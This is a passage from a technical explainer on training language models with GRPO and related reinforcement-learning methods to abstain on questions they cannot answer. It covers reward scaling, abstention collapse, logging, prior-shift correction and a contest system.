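Doubling every reward on a question turns ∇*J*ᵢ into 2∇*J*ᵢ, and including the question twice turns *n*ᵢ into 2*n*ᵢ, so both changes double the same term. In a set of 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions, applying either change to the unanswerable ones makes them count as 600, and the mix behaves as if 46% of it were unanswerable. Elkan's equivalence between copies and weights therefore holds here. The KL anchor makes the two changes differ slightly, because only copying a question also doubles the penalty for moving away from the starting model on that question.

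Under GRPO, only the number of copies counts. Multiplying every reward on a question by *k* gives

$$\frac{k r_i-\operatorname{mean}(k r)}{\operatorname{std}(k r)}=\frac{k\,(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r))}{k\,\operatorname{std}(r)}=A_i$$

Suppose that abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Under GRPO, raising the 1 to 2 has no effect, so the 300 questions still carry the same weight in training. Adding a second copy of a question does have an effect, because the model samples a new group of responses for it. A developer who wants to weight questions without copying them can multiply the advantages after GRPO has calculated them.

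### Training without the division

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, for example, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same as RLOO, the algorithm in Che and colleagues' main experiments, apart from a constant factor (8/7 for groups of eight). Without the division, doubling the reward once again has the same effect as doubling the questions, and a penalty of 4.5 keeps its full effect even when answers are rare.

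Dropping the division also changes the relative influence of questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, in large groups, a question on which the model succeeds with probability *p* has influence proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) with the division and to *p*(1 − *p*) without it. Success on an unanswerable question means abstaining. With the division, a question on which the model abstains 1% of the time has about a fifth of the influence of one on which it abstains half the time. Without it, the fraction is about one twenty-fifth, so a model that seldom abstains would be slower to start learning to abstain.

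In ordinary maths training, keeping or dropping the division hardly affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it averaged 34.24% over eight maths tests with GRPO and 34.23% with Dr. GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found little effect when maths answers were scored only as right or wrong, but better results without the division when a reward model gave noisy scores. Dropping the division is riskier when training combines several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, it produced the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it. Abstention training often has a second reward too, for citations or explanations.

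The case for dropping the division is strongest when the model reports a confidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The division steadily pushed the forecast probabilities too close to 0 or 1 under both scores, with no significant difference in accuracy.

Suppose that all the forecasts in a group are close to 0.7. The Brier score favours the higher forecasts if the event occurs and the lower ones if it doesn't. Without division by the standard deviation, the score pushes forecasts down harder than it pushes them up, so the two pushes balance when the event occurs 70% of the time. Dividing makes the pushes equal in size, and the forecasts then drift towards 1 whenever the event is more likely than not. Che and colleagues, who also advise dropping the division, expect the distortion to shrink as groups grow. But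 that requires the outcome to vary within a group, which it doesn't when every response gives the same answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to answer technical questions from its staff. A correct answer saves ten minutes, a wrong one takes half an hour to fix, and an abstention passes the question to a colleague with no gain or loss. A wrong answer therefore loses three times as much time as a correct one saves, so λ = 3 and the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

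The developer next samples several answers to each training question, without letting the model abstain, and sorts the questions by accuracy. The score for answering is 4*q* − 3, where *q* is the accuracy. The figures in this example are invented, and the last column assumes that each group of eight responses contains one abstention.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average score for answering | Total score | Average GRPO advantage of the abstention |
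|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 95% | +0.80 | +320 | −1.92 |
| Medium | 300 | 80% | +0.20 | +60 | −0.58 |
| Hard | 200 | 30% | −1.80 | −360 | +1.01 |
| Unanswerable | 100 | 0% | −3.00 | −300 | +2.65 |
| All | 1,000 | 68% | −0.28 | −280 | −0.47 |

A model that answers every question gets an average reward of -0.28 per question, so this mix meets the first condition for collapse in Che and colleagues' theory. The developer can make that average positive in several ways.

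One way to cancel the deficit is to add easy questions. Each contributes 0.80, so 350 are enough. Adding 400 raises the average to +0.03 and lowers the unanswerable share from 10% to 7%. Removing unanswerable questions instead would mean discarding 94 of the 100, leaving almost none to learn from. A harsher penalty requires many more easy questions. In the earlier example with λ = 4.5 and accuracies of 25% and 95%, easy questions would have to make up more than 81% of the mix instead of 20%.

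The model learns little from easy questions about when to abstain, though. If it attempts them every time, 66% of groups of eight contain only correct answers and have no effect on it. The other groups improve its accuracy. Easy questions discourage abstention only once the model has begun to abstain on them, so they can slow a collapse, but the model cannot learn from them where the 75% line is. To learn that, it needs questions on both sides of the line, such as the medium and hard ones here. Too many easy questions lead to the opposite failure, as happened in KARL's run on easy questions. The first stage of KARL's normal training offers some of the same protection against collapse without extra questions.

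The developer could also lower the penalty. Answering everything breaks even when λ equals the ratio of correct to wrong answers, here 68 to 32, or 2.1. With λ = 2, answering everything earns an average reward of +0.04, but the model learns to answer when its confidence is above 67% instead of 75%. No tier in this example falls between those thresholds, although real questions would. The developer could raise the penalty to 3 once accuracy on the mix passes 75%. Che and colleagues calculate break-even penalties of 1.17, 1.00, 0.79 and 0.73 for four models on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, and conclude that no single penalty is safe for training every model.

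The third option is to improve the model before reinforcement learning. If supervised training or better retrieval raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on the medium questions and from 30% to 55% on the hard ones, the average reward would be +0.04. No improvement helps on unanswerable questions, however, so with λ = 3, answering everything loses reward on average once more than a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, however good the model is. In general, the limit on the unanswerable share is 1/(1 + λ).

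The grader is worth checking before any of these changes, because a grader that rejects correct answers to 7% of all the questions would account for the whole deficit of 0.28 by itself.

### How far to trust the sign of the average

A negative average reward for answering is a warning sign, but it doesn't make a lasting collapse certain. In Che and colleagues' simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, answering everything lost reward at any penalty above about 1.2. Yet at every penalty they tried up to 3.5, the model was answering some questions by time 10. At a penalty of 4, reaching that point took between 7,400 and more than 10 million units of time, depending on how well the model's internal signal separated the questions it knew from the rest. A developer might therefore see no problem at one penalty and a very long collapse at a slightly higher one.

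The average score also describes plain policy gradient, but GRPO can push in the opposite direction. If abstentions are equally rare on all questions, the advantage of an abstention in the table's last column averages −0.47 over the whole mix, so GRPO would at first discourage abstaining. When seven attempts are correct, the rewards in a group hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the push against abstaining. When some attempts fail, the penalty of 3 spreads the rewards out, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the push.

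These advantages follow from the formula and are not published findings. They may help explain why the model that Wei and colleagues trained with the equivalent of λ = 3 didn't collapse into always abstaining, even though answering everything would have lost reward. A developer who uses GRPO should calculate this average advantage as well as the average score.

### What to log during training

Average reward is a poor guide to what the model is doing. In the worked example, a model that answers every answerable question and abstains on the rest has 90% coverage and earns an average of +0.02, the same as a model that answers only 25 of the easy questions and has 2.5% coverage. The best policy, answering the easy and medium questions, earns +0.38. Contest scores have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024), by a team that entered a contest scored in this way,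 criticizes the scoring because a system could get a satisfactory score by replying "I don't know" to everything.

The most useful thing to log is coverage on a held-out set of questions that the model is known to solve. Every abstention on such a set is a false abstention, so measuring coverage also gives the false-abstention rate. Building the set takes many samples per question, which is why Che and colleagues drew 256. With only 16 samples, all 16 answers must be correct to show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above a 75% threshold.

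Che and colleagues counted a run as collapsed when the median probability of answering these questions stayed below half its starting value at consecutive checks. A developer could use the same rule as an alarm, but would need to check often at first because a collapse can happen within ten steps. The mean is worth recording too, since the median can recover while the model still declines many questions.

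Forced-answer accuracy shows whether a model that abstains has lost the ability to answer correctly or has only stopped answering. If coverage falls while forced accuracy stays at 95%, the reward or the mix is at fault, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint with different settings may fix it. If both fall, training has damaged the model, and some of the new abstentions are correct. Forcing an answer is easy when the model chooses between two symbols. With free text, the developer has to edit the prompt to remove the option of abstaining and ask for a best guess, which a heavily trained model may still refuse to give.

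The make-up of the sampled groups can give an earlier warning. Groups with both abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones appear much sooner than groups in which every response abstains. A developer can compare the number of these groups with the number containing both abstentions and correct answers, in each difficulty tier. If these groups spread from the hard questions to the medium ones, the model is starting to abstain where it shouldn't. The share of groups in which every response abstains rises late. With groups of eight, it is 0.4% when the model abstains half the time, 43% at an abstention rate of 90% and 92% at 99%. It also depends on group size. For groups of 256, it is only 77.4% even when the model answers just one time in 1,000.

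These counts need a strict definition of abstention. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, groups "I don't know" with requests to clarify the question and empty responses after system errors. Under that definition, a software fault could be mistaken for the model abstaining more often.

If the alarm goes off, the developer can look for the cause by repeating the start of training without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, as in Che and colleagues' control run. Because a collapse can appear early, the repeat need not take much compute.

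### Training at 30% and deploying at 5%

Developers often make the share of unanswerable questions higher in training than in use, because a model needs enough examples to learn from. In another invented example, 30% of the training questions are unanswerable but only 5% of users' questions are, and the model sorts questions by how complete they look.

| How the question looks | Share of answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions | Probability unanswerable, training | Probability unanswerable, in use |
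|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 10% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Doubtful | 15% | 30% | 46.2% | 9.5% |
| Incomplete | 5% | 60% | 83.7% | 38.7% |

If the model gets 92% of answerable questions right, its chance of being correct on a doubtful question is 50% in training and 83% in use. With a 75% threshold for answering, it learns to abstain on doubtful questions that it should answer for users.

Out of 10,000 users' questions, 1,575 would be doubtful, and 1,425 of those would have an answer. If the model declined all the doubtful questions, it would withhold 1,311 correct answers and avoid 264 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering them all would score 519 points more than declining them.

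Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe how to correct the probabilities without retraining. Each class's probability is multiplied by its new share and divided by its old one, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. For unanswerable questions, with a training share *s* and a new share *s*′, a reported probability *u* becomes

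$$u' = \frac{u\,\dfrac{s'}{s}}{u\,\dfrac{s'}{s}+(1-u)\,\dfrac{1-s'}{1-s}}$$

For the doubtful questions, *u* = 0.462 gives 0.077 for "unanswerable" and 0.731 for "answerable". Dividing 0.077 by the sum of the two gives 9.5%. With two classes, this correction is the same as the one in Elkan's second theorem.

The formula requires the new share, which a developer may not know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled questions with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first step corrects every question's probability using the current estimate of the share, starting with the training share. The second averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. In the example, the first three rounds give 17.6%, 12.3% and 9.6%, and further rounds approach 5%.

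They tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Estimated share | Accuracy uncorrected | Corrected with the estimate | Corrected with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
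| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

On artificial data with a true share of 10%, Saerens and colleagues got an average estimate of 14.7%. The estimates were good enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, but a similar error would matter more when the true share is 5%. If people can label 400 real questions by hand, that is probably safer, because the standard error at a share of 5% is only about one percentage point.

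Applying the correction when the share hasn't changed can slightly reduce accuracy, so the paper also gives a statistical test to apply first. The test compares how well the old and new shares fit the unlabelled data. On the artificial data, it detected every real change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without a change.

The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate and, like Elkan's theorems, that the questions within each class stay the same. Artificial unanswerable questions may break the second assumption if they differ from the incomplete questions users write. A model trained to say "I don't know" gives a decision instead of a probability, so the developer would need to use the model's outputs to find its probability of abstaining.

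The developer can also correct the balance during training. In plain policy gradient, if 30% of the questions are unanswerable, multiplying their rewards by 0.123 gives them the weight they would have at 5%. Scaling the rewards has no effect under GRPO, so the developer has to multiply the advantages by 0.123 instead.

### The DB3 system

*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team made these choices for a contest entry. The team's system answers questions about photographs, many taken with cameras worn on glasses. It came second in two of the contest's three tasks and first in the third, and won the grand prize for questions about first-person images. The contest gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

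The team called a question unanswerable if their current system struggled to answer it correctly, so most of these questions were probably beyond its knowledge. For supervised training, they changed the target answers to these questions to "I don't know", much as R-Tuning does. They also trained the model on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer a correct answer over "I don't know" on questions it could answer, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer on the rest. For GRPO, the reward was +*k* for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

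Setting *k* = 1 reproduces the contest's scoring, with a threshold of one half. In general the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*), so *k* = 2 lowers it to one third. Dividing the three rewards by *k* gives the ternary reward with λ = 1/*k*, so raising *k* is another way to lower the penalty. Xia and colleagues do not state which value they used in the end.

Their retrieval results show how a better starting point could replace a larger *k*. In the second task, which added web search, they estimated that the system could answer about 33% of questions correctly with the original query, and about 44% when a fine-tuned model first rewrote the query to name what was in the picture. If training accuracy had matched these estimates, answering everything would have given a positive average reward only with *k* above 2.0 for the original queries and above 1.3 for the rewritten ones.

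Xia and colleagues call their training to control hallucination "highly unstable", and do not compare the three training methods. They saved many versions of the model and considered choosing the best one for each subject area. If no version had a positive score in an area, the system could decline every question there, which is sensible under the contest's rules because 0 is better than a negative score. In an area where the best version is right 45% of the time, declining every question gains 0.10 points per question but withholds all of those correct answers. This kind of elaborate selection improved the scores on their own validation questions but overfitted heavily, so they chose more simply for the final system.
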